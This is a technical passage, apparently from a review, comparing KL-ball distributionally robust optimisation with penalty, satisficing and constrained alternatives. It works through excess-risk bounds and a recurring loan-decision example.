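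Two actions are enough to show the effect. The first has a loss that is N(0, 1) under P0, and the second has a constant loss just below √(2ρ). The first action's worst-case mean loss over the ball is √(2ρ), so the robust rule picks the second. If the first action's true mean loss is −√(2ρ), the divergence is exactly ρ and P is still in the ball, but the robust rule's excess risk is nearly 2√(2ρ). At ρ = 0.02 that is 0.4, whereas the published leading term, √ρ, is 0.14. A smaller ball doesn't change the ratio between them, because both are proportional to √ρ. The nominal rule picks the first action and has no excess risk.

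Proposition C.1 assumes a bounded loss, but a coin-flip loss, which is bounded, gives a similar result. If the first action loses 0 or 1 with equal probability under P0 and ρ is again 0.02, its risk over the ball ranges from about 0.40 to 0.60. If the alternative action has a constant loss just below 0.60, the robust rule's excess risk can reach almost 0.20, while the published leading term is 0.07.

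With the missing term restored and the constant corrected, the bound for a small ball is

excess risk of r ≤ [R(r; P) − W(r)] + √(2ρv) + [R(b; P0) − R(b; P)],

up to terms that shrink faster than √ρ. If the shift makes even the best decision worse than the model predicted, the last bracket is negative, and leaving it out is harmless. Otherwise, for P inside the ball, the last bracket is at most about √(2ρv), because a small reweighting can lower a risk by as much as it can raise it. The excess risk inside the ball is therefore at most about 2√(2ρv), which the example with the normal loss approaches.

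### What a ball that is too small costs

For a loss in [0, B], Pinsker's inequality gives a version without approximations. Let K be the smallest divergence of P from any member of the ball. Then, for P outside the ball,

excess risk of r ≤ B√(K/2) + B√(ρ/2) + B√(D/2).

In the Gaussian case, √K is at most √D − √ρ. The first two terms then add up to at most B√(D/2), and the whole bound is at most √2·B·√D, the same as the nominal rule's bound.

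For other shifts, the learner can use the mixture that puts weight ρ/D on P and the rest on P0. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's divergence from P0 is at most (ρ/D)·D = ρ, and it lies in the ball. Its total variation distance from P is 1 − ρ/D times that of P0, which limits the overshoot to (1 − ρ/D)·B√(D/2). The full bound becomes

B√(D/2) · (2 + √(ρ/D) − ρ/D).

The factor in parentheses is 2 for the nominal rule and reaches its maximum of 2.25 when ρ is a quarter of D. A learner whose ball is too small to contain P thus has a guarantee at most one-eighth weaker than the nominal learner's, for any shift with finite D. This is a strong argument for using a ball even when the radius is a guess, as long as the guess isn't too high. When ρ exceeds D, the bound is B√(ρ/2) + B√(D/2), which keeps growing with ρ.

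Xue and Sun see a further advantage in the robust rule because its bound inside the ball involves only the best decision's loss, while their bound for the nominal rule takes the largest divergence over all decisions. But the nominal bound only has to cover two decisions, the nominal rule's choice a and the best decision b. Let s_a and s_b be the standard deviations of their losses under P0. For P inside a small ball, the nominal rule's excess risk is at most about √(2ρ)(s_a + s_b), and the robust rule's is at most about 2√(2ρ)s_b. The robust bound is lower if the nominal choice's loss varies more than the best decision's, and higher if it varies less.

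### When the data respond to the model

Xue and Sun prove their results for performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data. For instance, applicants who learn how a lender scores them may change their behaviour to get a better score. In this example, the nominal model maps each possible scoring rule to the distribution of applicants it would produce, and the learner places a ball of radius ρ around each of these distributions.

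The missing term matters more here because each decision has its own true distribution. Proposition 3.3 assumes only that the ball at the robust decision contains the true distribution there. The true distribution at the best decision could lie far outside its ball and give a much lower risk than the model predicts, and then ρ does not bound the excess risk. The corrected bound requires the balls at both decisions to contain their true distributions.

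Their toy example also shows what a ball can do beyond its radius. The decision is a number x between −1 and 1, and the loss is xZ. With the example's constants set to 1, Z is normal with variance 1 and a mean of 1 + x under the nominal map. The nominal risk is x² + x, which is lowest at x = −0.5. The ball adds √(2ρ)|x| to this risk, which, like the lasso penalty, pulls the decision towards zero. At ρ = 0.02, the robust decision is x = −0.4.

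| Shift in the mean of Z | D | In the ball? | Excess risk, nominal rule | Excess risk, robust rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.2 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0.01 |
| −0.2 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.01 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0.08 | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Because x is negative, a lower mean of Z is harmful. In the last row, P is well outside the ball, and the robust rule has a quarter of the nominal rule's excess risk. In the first row, P is inside the ball, and the nominal rule has the lower excess risk.

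The robust rule's advantage in worst-case risk shrinks to zero as the data become less responsive to x, if both rules have to stay in the permitted range of −1 to 1. Xue and Sun claim that the advantage grows without limit, but the formula behind their claim puts the nominal decision outside that range.

The main experiment used 14,878 borrowers from a public credit-scoring data set, half of whom had defaulted. A logistic model predicted default from nine features, and simulated applicants could manipulate three of them. Each applicant changed each of the three by ε times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowered the predicted probability of default. The nominal map assumed ε = 0.5, but the true ε could lie anywhere in a range around 0.5, the widest being 0 to 1.

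As the radius grew, the robust model's risk became more even across the values of ε. The robust model could reduce worst-case risk more when the range of ε was wide. With a small or moderate radius it could beat the nominal model, but with a very large one it did worse. The robust model with a radius of 0.04 also had a lower balanced error rate (the average of the error rates for defaulters and non-defaulters) at every ε from 0 to 1. That includes 0.5, where the nominal map was correct, so protection against a wrong ε cannot be the whole explanation. Both rules were trained on cross-entropy, and a rule with higher cross-entropy can still have a lower error rate.

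Strictly speaking, no KL ball could have covered any of the misspecified maps. The nominal map moves each borrower in the training sample by a fixed amount, and a different ε moves the same borrower somewhere else, so D is infinite. Xue and Sun instead estimated D as if the features were Gaussian, which makes it proportional to (ε − 0.5)² and to a quadratic function of the weights on the three features. This estimate fell as ρ increased, because the robust learner relied less on features that applicants can manipulate, which brought the true distribution closer to the nominal one. A learner cannot do this when the data don't depend on the model.

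In a second experiment on the same data, the learner assumed that applicants could manipulate only two features, when they could also manipulate the other seven. The learner fixed μ instead of ρ. The nominal rule did better when the assumption was right, but when the assumption was moderately or badly wrong, the robust rule did better in the worst case. In a third experiment, on synthetic data with a 20% minority, the robust rule narrowed the gap in risk between the minority and the majority but raised the overall risk. All three experiments simulated the response to the model, so they don't show how real applicants would react.

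### Learning the centre from a sample

The learner often has to estimate the centre of the ball from n records. Some guarantees for this setting bound the excess risk under P, the distribution that produced the records. Others bound the worst-case excess risk over the ball centred on P, which Aigner-Horev and colleagues call "robust excess risk".

*Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zeng and Lam, 2021) bounds excess risk under P, starting from the same split into overshoot and conservatism. The probability that the robust rule's excess risk is above ε is at most the probability that the set misses P plus the probability, given coverage, that W(b) − R(b; P) is above ε. This bound involves the loss of only the best decision, whereas standard bounds for empirical risk minimisation must control the sampling error of every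 available decision at once, so they become weaker as the model class becomes richer.

Their general theorem for φ-divergence balls, which include KL balls, lets the learner choose the centre. It keeps the term R(b; P0) − R(b; P), which Xue and Sun's later proofs drop, but it gives no explicit rate for KL. With continuous data, the learner would first have to smooth the sample so that the ball could contain P, which adds another error.

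The closest explicit result is for a chi-square ball when the data can take only m values. Excess risk falls at the rate n^(−1/2), but the theorem requires n to be at least 10⁶m²/(p³δ²), where p is the probability of the rarest value and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For the lender, with m = 2 and p = δ = 0.05, that is about 13 trillion records, so only the theorem's rate is useful.

A ball does best in this analysis when the best decision has the same loss on every case, because conservatism then adds no loss. Zeng and Lam test such a problem. In one dimension, its loss is x²/2 + zx, where z has mean zero, so the best decision is x = 0. Empirical risk minimisation sets x to minus the sample mean of z, which is almost never exactly zero. A small KL ball adds approximately √(2ρ)·s·|x| to the average loss, where s is the sample standard deviation of z. This penalty has a kink at zero,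 so the robust rule picks exactly x = 0 whenever the sample mean is within √(2ρ)·s of zero. With ρ = 1.92/n, that happens in about 95% of large samples.

The example shows that sampling error alone can justify a ball in some problems, but only if the learner has a reason to expect the best decision to be a safe one, as a lender with access to good collateral might. This is consistent with Lam's theorem that a ball brings no first-order gain, because the theorem assumes that the decision responds smoothly to the data.

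Zeng and Lam also allow the distribution to shift after training. They enlarge the set by the distance between the training and test distributions, so the learner must know that distance, and they derive explicit bounds for sets based on distances other than KL. They argue that the robust rule could have a large advantage here, but they compare only upper bounds. A standard bound for the nominal rule multiplies the shift by a factor that covers every decision, while the robust bound uses only the best decision's loss.

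### Rates for the worst case

Worst-case excess risk fits into the same split. If sampling error leaves the learner's worst-case risk ε above the minimum, the middle bracket can be as large as ε instead of zero. The excess risk under any P in the ball is then at most ε plus the conservatism term. Even if ε shrinks quickly as the learner gets more records, that doesn't reduce the conservatism term.

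Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive rates for the Cressie–Read family of φ-divergences, which is indexed by a parameter k. Chi-square divergence is the case k = 2, and KL divergence is the limit as k falls to 1. With k* = k/(k − 1), worst-case excess risk falls as n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to a logarithmic factor. They prove that no method can achieve a better power of n across all problems.

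The error shrinks much more slowly with sample size as k approaches 1, the KL case. Halving it takes about four times as many records at k = 2, eight times as many at k = 1.5 and 2,048 times as many at k = 1.1. This is because the worst case depends on the k*-th moment of large losses, and high moments are hard to estimate from a sample. For KL, the learner must estimate the mean of exp(L/μ), and the finite-sample theorem doesn't apply. The rates above are for the hardest problems, but Duchi and Namkoong show that when the worst-case risk is smooth enough, the fitted parameters approach their target at the usual rate of n^(−1/2).

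Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, also bound worst-case excess risk, again only for k above 1. Their rate of n^(−1/(2k*)), which is n^(−1/4) for chi-square divergence, is slower. But they measure the richness of the model class by how well it can fit random noise, so their bound covers some classes that the earlier argument doesn't, such as classifiers that label every point inside an interval as positive.

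Another of their theorems bounds the robust rule's ordinary risk under P, not its excess risk. For a loss in [0, 1] and k = 2, the bound is √(1 + 2ρ) times the square root of the lowest possible risk, plus a sampling error. If the lowest possible risk is 0.04 and ρ is 0.5, the bound is 0.28 even with unlimited data.

| Source | Uncertainty set | Quantity bounded | Rate in n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
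| Zeng and Lam | Chi-square ball, finitely many outcomes | Excess risk under P | n^(−1/2) |
| Duchi and Namkoong | Cressie–Read ball, k > 1 | Worst-case excess risk | n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to logarithms |
| Zhou and Liu | Cressie–Read ball, k > 1 | Worst-case excess risk | n^(−1/(2k*)) |
| Aigner-Horev and colleagues | Cressie–Read ball, k > 1, 0-1 loss | Worst-case excess risk | n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to logarithms |

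For 0-1 loss, Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that ordinary empirical risk minimisation achieves the rate in the table, as expected when both rules choose the same classifier. Unlike the earlier bounds, theirs return to the ordinary rates as ρ goes to zero. If some classifier makes no mistakes, the number of records needed to bring the ordinary error rate below ε is proportional to 1/ε, but for the worst-case error over a chi-square ball of fixed radius it is proportional to 1/ε².

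They leave the rate for KL open and suggest that the required sample may grow faster than any power of 1/ε. The difficulty comes from rare mistakes, because as a classifier's nominal error p goes to zero, its worst-case error over a KL ball falls only as fast as ρ/log(1/p). At ρ = 0.05, an error rate of one in a million can rise to 0.64% over a KL ball but only to 0.03% over a chi-square ball of the same radius. To keep the worst-case error over the KL ball below 1%, the nominal error must be below about 1 in 40,000, and to keep it below 0.5%, the nominal error must be below about 1 in 12 million. Halving the target therefore takes roughly 300 times as many records, even if the classifier makes no mistakes on them.

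## The case for a penalty in place of a fixed set

An ordinary uncertainty set gives the same guarantee for every distribution inside it, however extreme, and none for any distribution outside. A lender who uses a ball of radius 0.05 therefore has the full guarantee for a distribution at divergence 0.049 and none for one at 0.051. *A Soft Robust Model for Optimization Under Ambiguity* (Ben-Tal, Bertsimas and Brown, 2010) addresses this weakness by proposing a limit on risk that loosens as distributions become more extreme.

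### Limits that loosen with distance

Let U(δ) be a family of sets that grow with δ, and let τ be a target for risk. The soft robust constraint requires

R(d; Q) ≤ τ + δ for every δ ≥ 0 and every Q in U(δ).

If c(Q) is the smallest δ for which U(δ) contains Q, the constraint is the same as

max over Q of { R(d; Q) − c(Q) } ≤ τ.

For suitable sets, the left-hand side is a convex risk measure, a score for uncertain losses with three properties: a loss that is always larger never scores lower, adding a fixed amount to the loss adds the same amount to the score, and a weighted average of two losses never scores above the same weighted average of their scores. Worst-case risk over a fixed set also has these properties, and it doubles when every loss doubles, which the soft version need not do.

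Ben-Tal, Bertsimas and Brown tested soft robustness on an asset-allocation problem with 25 years of market data. In every case they tried, it gave a higher average return out of sample than the ordinary robust approach, and its bad outcomes were worse by a relatively small amount. An investor who cares mainly about bad outcomes could still prefer the fixed set.

Globalised robust optimisation is a compromise that keeps a fixed set and puts a larger one around it. Li and Xing (2022), in *Globalized Distributionally Robust Optimization Based on Samples*, explain that a constraint must hold throughout the inner set but may fail in the outer set by an amount that depends on the distance from the inner set. When the sets contain distributions, the inner set covers a normal range and the outer set covers everything physically possible. Li and Xing apply the idea to outcomes instead. They choose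 a core set of outcomes that contains the main samples. For any outcome outside the core, one of their models reduces the loss by an amount that grows with the outcome's distance from the core, so remote outcomes still count, but for less.

### The penalty rule and its guarantee

If U(δ) is the KL ball of radius δ/μ, then c(Q) is μ KL(Q‖P0). The score of a decision becomes

V_μ(d) = max over Q of { R(d; Q) − μ KL(Q‖P0) } = μ log E0[exp(L/μ)],

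where the second equality follows from the argument that gave the worst case over a ball. The penalty rule chooses the decision with the lowest score. Its adversary may pick any distribution but pays μ per unit of divergence. A very high price leaves only the nominal risk, while a price near zero leaves the highest possible loss.

Economists call this criterion "multiplier preferences" and the worst case over a ball "constraint preferences". In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent relate both to robust control, a theory for assessing decision rules when the decision maker distrusts the model.

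Because V_μ(d) is a maximum over all distributions, every P satisfies

R(d; P) ≤ V_μ(d) + μD.

*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) gives this bound for a broad class of penalties. The bound applies at any finite D, however large. For the unsecured loan at μ = 0.94, the score is 0.085. If 20% of borrowers default, D is 0.140 and the limit on risk is 0.217. If D is infinite, the bound doesn't limit the risk, but for a bounded loss total variation still can, as it did for the ball.

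The guarantee on risk leads to one on excess risk. Let g be the penalty rule's choice and b the best decision under P. Since g has the lowest score,

R(g; P) − R(b; P) ≤ V_μ(b) + μD − R(b; P).

For a loss in [0, B], V_μ(b) exceeds the nominal risk of b by at most B²/(8μ), by Hoeffding's lemma (a bound on the average exponential of a bounded variable). The nominal risk of b exceeds its true risk by at most B√(D/2). Therefore

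excess risk of g ≤ B²/(8μ) + μD + B√(D/2).

The bound is smallest at μ = B/√(8D), where it equals √2·B·√D, the same as the nominal rule's bound. Doubling or halving μ from this value makes the bound one-eighth larger. For still larger μ, B√(D/2) can replace the term μD, because V_μ(g) is never below the nominal risk of g. The bound then stays within one-eighth of the nominal rule's, however large μ is. As μ falls below half the best value, the bound keeps growing.

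The ball's bound follows the same pattern, so the penalty has no advantage on this comparison.

### When the ball and the penalty agree

In the new notation, the worst-case risk over a ball is

W(d) = min over μ of { V_μ(d) + μρ }.

Let r be the robust rule's choice and μ* its multiplier. Together they minimise V_μ(d) + μρ over all decisions d and multipliers μ, so r minimises V_μ*(d) + μ*ρ when μ is fixed at μ*. Since μ*ρ is the same for every decision, r also minimises V_μ*(d). A learner who sets the penalty equal to the ball's multiplier μ* can therefore choose the same decision as the robust rule.

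The penalty rule's μ has to be the multiplier of the decision the robust rule chooses. At ρ = 0.05, the unsecured loan, which the robust rule rejects, has a multiplier of 0.94. The penalty rule at μ = 0.94 accepts that loan, because its value of 0.085 is below the secured loan's 0.10. The secured loan's multiplier is zero, and when μ is near zero the penalty rule also picks the secured loan. It switches to the unsecured loan at μ ≈ 0.73.

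Some penalty multipliers may not correspond to any radius. The robust rule picks the unsecured loan only when ρ is below 0.021, and the loan's multiplier is then above 1.34, so no radius leads the rule to choose the loan with a multiplier between 0 and 1.34. If the loss is convex and the decisions form a continuous range, every multiplier corresponds to some radius.

*Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (Christensen, 2019) describes the same link for decisions over time. In that setting, multiplier and constraint preferences are observationally equivalent but rank the alternatives differently, so two learners can make the same choice and then disagree when the options change.

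If every loan doubles in size, the unsecured loan loses 2 on a default and the secured loan costs 0.20. Every worst-case risk over the ball also doubles, so the robust rule's choice stays the same. But at μ = 0.94, the unsecured loan's score rises from 0.085 to 0.296, and the penalty rule switches to the secured loan. Each extra default now adds twice the loss for the same penalty, so the adversary raises the default rate to 31% instead of 13%. The robust rule fixes the divergence it guards against, while the penalty rule fixes the penalty per unit of divergence and so guards against larger shifts when the possible losses are larger. A bank may want to be more cautious with large loans, but a larger loan is not evidence that the default model is wrong.

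The two learners also state different guarantees for the same decision. For the unsecured loan, the ball of radius 0.05 gives a limit of 0.132 for every distribution inside it. The penalty at μ = 0.94 gives a limit of 0.085 when P0 is correct, and this limit rises linearly with D, reaching 0.132 at D = 0.05 and continuing beyond it. A robust learner can give the same rising limit, which is the ball's linear bound, by reporting the multiplier as well as the worst case.

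### Fixing the target instead of the price

Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, ask the learner for an acceptable loss in place of a radius or a price. With Δ as the chosen measure of distance between distributions, their rule solves

minimise k over d and k ≥ 0, subject to R(d; Q) ≤ τ + k·Δ(Q, P0) for every Q.

The target τ must be at least the lowest nominal risk; otherwise no decision satisfies the constraint at Q = P0. The slope k, which Long and colleagues call fragility, is the rate at which risk may exceed the target as the distribution moves away from P0. Robust satisficing picks the decision with the smallest slope.

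When Δ is KL divergence, the constraint is that the penalised score V_k(d) is at most τ, and the rule finds the smallest k for which some decision meets it. With τ = 0.09, the secured loan misses the target even under P0, and the unsecured loan needs a k of at least 0.86. At a true default rate of 20%, the unsecured loan's risk is guaranteed to be at most 0.09 + 0.86 × 0.140, or about 0.21, and its true risk is 0.20. With τ = 0.10, the secured loan meets the target under every distribution, so its smallest k is zero and the rule selects it.

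The rule ranks all decisions with a slope of zero equally, even when one is better than another. If another secured loan cost only 0.07 per applicant, a lender using the rule with τ = 0.10 would rank the two loans equally, although the first costs 0.03 more whatever happens.

Satisficing can also produce decisions that no ball would, as in an inventory problem from Long and colleagues. A firm supplies ten locations, each of which may demand up to one unit, and the nominal demand is zero everywhere. Stock ordered in advance costs 1 per unit, and emergency stock costs 2. The distance from the nominal case is total demand.

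If the firm guards against total demand of up to 4, the robust choice is to order nothing in advance, because the stock might sit in the wrong places and emergency orders cost at most 8. But the cost reaches 20 if every location demands a full unit.

With a target of 2, the satisficing firm orders 0.2 units for each location and has a slope of 1.6:

| Demand | Cost, nothing ordered | Cost, 0.2 ordered per location | Satisficing limit |
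| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One unit at 4 locations | 8 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.2 units at all 10 locations | 4 | 2 | 5.2 |
| One unit at all 10 locations | 20 | 18 | 18 |

The firm accepts a slightly higher worst-case cost inside the set in exchange for a lower cost in the extreme case outside it. It incurs a cost of 2 when there is no demand in return for that protection.

Long and colleagues mainly use Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, because a KL version gives no guarantee when P has support that P0 lacks. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, work out what the Wasserstein version implies for losses that change by at most H per unit of distance between outcomes. They show that the slope k never exceeds H. They set the target a fraction ε above the lowest nominal risk Z. If w is the Wasserstein distance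 between P and P0, their upper and lower bounds on risk together give

excess risk ≤ εZ + (k + H)w.

The second term covers any shift with finite w, so the learner doesn't need to specify a radius. The first term remains even when w is zero, because the learner accepted in advance a loss εZ above the nominal minimum.

### Satisficing when the truth leaves the set

*Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) extends the rule to a learner who doesn't know the reward function and must explore it. In each round, the learner sees a reference distribution for an outside condition, chooses an action, and then observes the condition and a noisy reward. The condition's true distribution may differ from the reference. The paper's algorithm, RoBOS, models the reward function with a Gaussian process (a probability model over functions) and uses optimistic reward estimates to pick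 the action with the lowest estimated fragility. Because the problem concerns rewards, the target is now a minimum.

They define two kinds of regret. Let ε_t be the shift in round t, κ_t the lowest fragility available, and y_t the true expected reward of the chosen action:

lenient regret = sum over t of max(0, τ − y_t);

robust satisficing regret = sum over t of max(0, τ − κ_t ε_t − y_t).

With high probability, robust satisficing regret over T rounds grows no faster than γ√T, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the shifts are. Here γ measures how much one can learn about the reward function from T observations. For very smooth functions, the bound is close to √T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. For rougher functions with many inputs, the bound can grow faster than T, which makes it too loose to be useful.

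The result holds for any shift because the benchmark falls as the shift grows. If the target is 0.6, the fragility is 2 and the shift is 0.2, an expected reward of 0.2 counts as zero regret, while lenient regret is 0.4. The bound on lenient regret has an extra term proportional to the total shift over all rounds, so the bound grows in proportion to T under a constant shift. Saday and colleagues point out that no algorithm can guarantee that lenient regret grows more slowly than T under every possible shift. Unlike excess risk, neither measure compares the action with the best one under P.

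In a synthetic test, the reference distribution was normal with mean 2 and variance 1, and the true one had mean 0 and variance 25. Saday and colleagues compared RoBOS with a ball method at three radii: a third of the distance between the two distributions, exactly that distance, and three times that distance. They measured distance by maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of smooth functions under the two distributions. RoBOS and the ball method with the exact radius settled on the one action that met the target. With the other two radii, the ball method settled on actions that missed the target, and its lenient regret kept growing.

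The largest ball led to a poor choice even though it contained the true distribution. RoBOS also benefited from its target, which Saday and colleagues had set at a level that only one action could reach. When they varied the settings, RoBOS stayed competitive with the ball method across a wide range, but at low targets it selected a different action with less reward and more robustness.

They also simulated insulin dosing for patients with type 1 diabetes who misjudge the carbohydrates in a meal. The target was a blood glucose level within 10 mg/dl of 112.5. The ball method could outperform RoBOS when it was given the exact shift in each round, but RoBOS did better when the estimate of the shift was too high or too low. These results support satisficing for a learner who has a firm target and little idea of the shift. A learner with a good estimate of the shift may do better with the ball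 method.

### What the axioms support

Decision theorists have asked which principles of consistent choice lead to a ball and which lead to a penalty. Andrews and colleagues set out the results for criteria of the form max over Q of { R(d; Q) − c(Q) }, which the soft constraint also has.

Certainty independence requires the ranking of two decisions to stay the same when a lottery might replace either of them with the same constant loss. Within this class, the criteria that satisfy it are exactly those that take a worst case over a fixed set. The penalty rule violates the principle. At μ = 0.94, the lender preferred the secured version of the double-sized loans. If a coin toss decides whether the loan is cancelled at zero loss, the expected losses equal those of the original loans, and the lender prefers the unsecured version.

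The sure-thing principle requires that when decisions have the same loss on some event, their ranking not depend on the value of that loss. The penalty rule satisfies it because the ranking depends only on E0[exp(L/μ)], a sum in which the common part cancels. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, used the principle to characterise the KL penalty. In Andrews and colleagues' version, two further axioms make μ the same for every parameter value and rule out a technical form of discontinuity.

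A decision rule based on a KL ball can violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose three states are equally likely under P0 and ρ = 0.1. Option A loses 1 in the first state and nothing in the second. Option B loses 0.66 in both.

| Common loss in the third state | Worst-case risk, A | Worst-case risk, B | Robust choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.552 | 0.569 | A |
| 1 | 0.862 | 0.848 | B |

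The common loss matters because the adversary has one divergence budget for all three states. With a common loss of 1, option A is bad in two states, and the adversary can put most of the probability on those two.

The axioms give a learner grounds for choosing between the ball and the penalty, but they don't show that either will have lower risk under P. The nominal rule satisfies both principles, so neither principle is by itself an argument for robustness.

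Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, address the question of a wrong set more directly. They distinguish structured models, which the decision maker has substantive reasons to consider, from unstructured ones, which serve only to represent possible errors in the structured models. Their entropic criterion lets the adversary choose any distribution but penalizes its KL divergence from the nearest structured model. If the penalty weight is infinite, the criterion reduces to the worst case over the structured models. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call such a decision maker misspecification neutral.

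For example, suppose the lender's structured models have default rates from 5% to 8%. A misspecification-neutral lender gives the unsecured loan a worst-case risk of 0.08 and chooses it. A lender with μ = 0.94 gives it a higher score, 0.133, and chooses the secured loan instead. A learner who treats a KL ball as the set of structured models and takes the worst case over it is also misspecification-neutral, because this rule makes no allowance for a true distribution outside the ball.

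### Combining a hard set with a KL penalty

A plain KL penalty treats all errors in the model alike if they have the same divergence. Andrews and colleagues let the researcher rule some errors out and penalise the rest. Their constrained multiplier criterion is

max over Q in C of { R(d; Q) − μ KL(Q‖P0) },

where C is a hard set. If C contains the distributions for which certain functions φ average zero, and P0 is one of them, the score equals

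min over β of μ log E0[exp(L/μ − β·φ)].

The numbers β enforce the constraints. In the paper's example, two teams run an experiment, and the researcher trusts the first team but has doubts about the second. A hard constraint fixes the distribution of the first team's data, and the KL penalty applies to the distribution of the second team's data.

The lender could treat returning customers the same way. Suppose they make up half of all applicants and default at 2%, while new customers default at 8%. At μ = 0.65, a plain penalty gives the unsecured loan a score of 0.109, and the lender picks the secured loan. If the lender trusts the figures for returning customers and their share of applicants, only the default rate of new customers can change. The score then falls to 0.093, and the lender picks the unsecured loan. The guarantee now covers only distributions in C, so it may fail if returning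 customers also start to default more often.

Andrews and colleagues apply the criterion to estimating a parameter, such as the effect of a treatment, when the model of the data may be wrong. With squared-error loss and no hard constraints, the maximum likelihood estimator (the parameter value that makes the data most probable) remains optimal in large samples. The learner's concern about the model raises the penalised risk but doesn't change the estimate, much as a KL ball doesn't change the choice of classifier under 0-1 loss. Constraints on the higher moments of certain sample averages add a linear correction to the best estimate.

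### Is a price or a target easier to choose?

Replacing the radius leaves the learner with another number to set, and the lender's choice depends on that number just as much:

| Setting | The lender chooses the secured loan when |
| --- | --- |
| Radius ρ | ρ is above 0.021 |
| Price μ | μ is below 0.73 |
| Target τ | τ is at least 0.10 |

Of the three, the penalty rate is arguably the hardest to interpret. It is an amount of loss per unit of divergence, so it has to change whenever the learner measures losses in another currency. Strzalecki links the criterion's parameters to observable choices, so that they can be measured. But the attitude to model error revealed by a lender's past choices may not suit the next shift. Hansen and Sargent instead use detection-error probabilities to constrain the amount of robustness. Andrews and colleagues accept that researchers may find the penalty rate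 hard to specify. For problems with one parameter and one moment condition, they find that simple adaptive rules do nearly as well as much more flexible ones across different degrees of concern.

Long and colleagues argue that a target is more tangible than a radius because it is in the same units as the objective. This is persuasive when the target comes from outside the model, as with a safe range for blood glucose or the largest loss a bank can absorb. It is less persuasive when the learner sets the target as a percentage above the lowest nominal risk. Long and colleagues show that the lowest risk in a sample is on average no higher than the lowest true risk, so the target is based on an optimistic figure. If a model fits its training data perfectly, its nominal risk is zero, so a target set this way is also zero and leaves no tolerance.

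The lender would need a tolerance of 100% to choose the secured loan. Whether that tolerance is sensible depends on whether defaults in the new market will be nearer 6% or 20%, which the lender cannot learn from the target. Li and colleagues found in experiments that satisficing was less sensitive to its setting than the ball method was, so a poor guess does less harm. But a learner with useful information about the size of the shift still has to convert it into a target.

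## The case for a different set or a different objective

The KL ball has two defects that the learner cannot fix by changing the radius, the penalty weight or the target. The worst-case expected loss can be infinite at every radius, and every distribution in a ball centred on a sample gives zero probability to outcomes missing from the sample. Fixing either defect requires a different centre, set or objective, and each of these can be wrong in a different way.

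### Losses with a heavy right tail

The formula for the worst case contains E0[exp(L/μ)], the moment generating function of the loss at 1/μ. For a log-normal or Pareto loss, this average is infinite at every μ > 0, so the formula gives an infinite worst case at every positive radius.

The adversary really can push the risk that high. Let p be the probability under P0 that the loss exceeds some large t. Suppose the adversary takes a share ε of the probability from all cases alike and gives it to the cases with losses above t, in their existing proportions. Because KL divergence is convex, this costs at most ε log(1/p), so a share of ε = ρ/log(1/p) keeps the distribution in the ball. If the loss is never negative, the risk is then at least

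ρt / log(1/p).

With an exponential tail, log(1/p) grows in proportion to t, so the ratio t/log(1/p) stays bounded. If the moment generating function is infinite at every positive argument, p does not shrink exponentially in t. Then log(1/p) is negligible relative to t at some arbitrarily large values of t, and the ratio is unbounded.

For example, let the loss exceed t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance 0.75. At ρ = 0.01, an adversary who shifts probability onto losses above a million can raise the risk to at least 241, and one who shifts it onto losses above a billion can raise the risk to at least 160,000. The robust rule cannot rank decisions with such losses, because their worst-case risks are all infinite.

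Hu and Hong prove the result by capping the loss and letting the cap rise. They also show that total variation, Hellinger distance and the Prokhorov metric have the same problem, because a ball in any of these distances contains a small KL ball. For instance, a total variation ball of radius 0.1 contains the KL ball of radius 0.02, by Pinsker's inequality. A chi-square ball avoids the problem if the loss has finite variance, because its worst case is at most m + √(2ρv), or 1.62 in the example. Hu and Hong suggest limiting the density ratio. If no case may become more than Λ times as likely, the worst-case risk of a nonnegative loss is at most Λ times its nominal risk.

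A program that works with sampled cases can hide the defect because it always returns a finite number, but that number grows without limit as the learner draws more cases.

### A ball around the sample stops growing at log n

As with the lender's unsecured loan, a large enough ball lets the adversary put all the probability on the highest loss. When P0 gives weight 1/n to each of n past cases, this happens once ρ reaches log n, which is 3.4 for 30 cases and 6.9 for 1,000. Increasing the radius further has no effect. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) encountered such a limit in an inventory experiment, where one KL method gave overlapping results at radii of 5 and 10.

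Smaller radii already let the adversary concentrate heavily on bad cases. Spreading the weight evenly over the worst k of n cases gives a KL divergence of log(n/k) from the empirical distribution, so the adversary can put all the weight on the worst 37% of the sample at a radius of 1, and on the worst 10% at a radius of 2.3.

Outcomes missing from the sample are a bigger problem than the upper limit on the radius. The chance that n independent draws all miss the top 1% of a distribution is 0.99ⁿ, or 85% for 16 draws and 28% for 128. If the right decision depends on that top 1%, reweighting the sample usually cannot identify that decision.

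### A KL ball around a fitted density

One repair keeps the KL ball but centres it on a density model fitted to the observed data, as Brenner and Amin (2026) do in *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model*. The adversary can then give more weight to high-loss outcomes that are missing from the data, and how much more depends on how likely the model makes them.

The optimisation can handle only a few scenarios, and a few independent draws from the model would probably miss the rare outcomes that matter. Brenner and Amin therefore build the scenario set in rounds. They draw a large batch from the model, compute the cost of the current decision on each draw, and select scenarios, favouring costly ones. Importance weights correct for this bias, so the ball stays centred on an estimate of the model. They then solve for a new decision and repeat.

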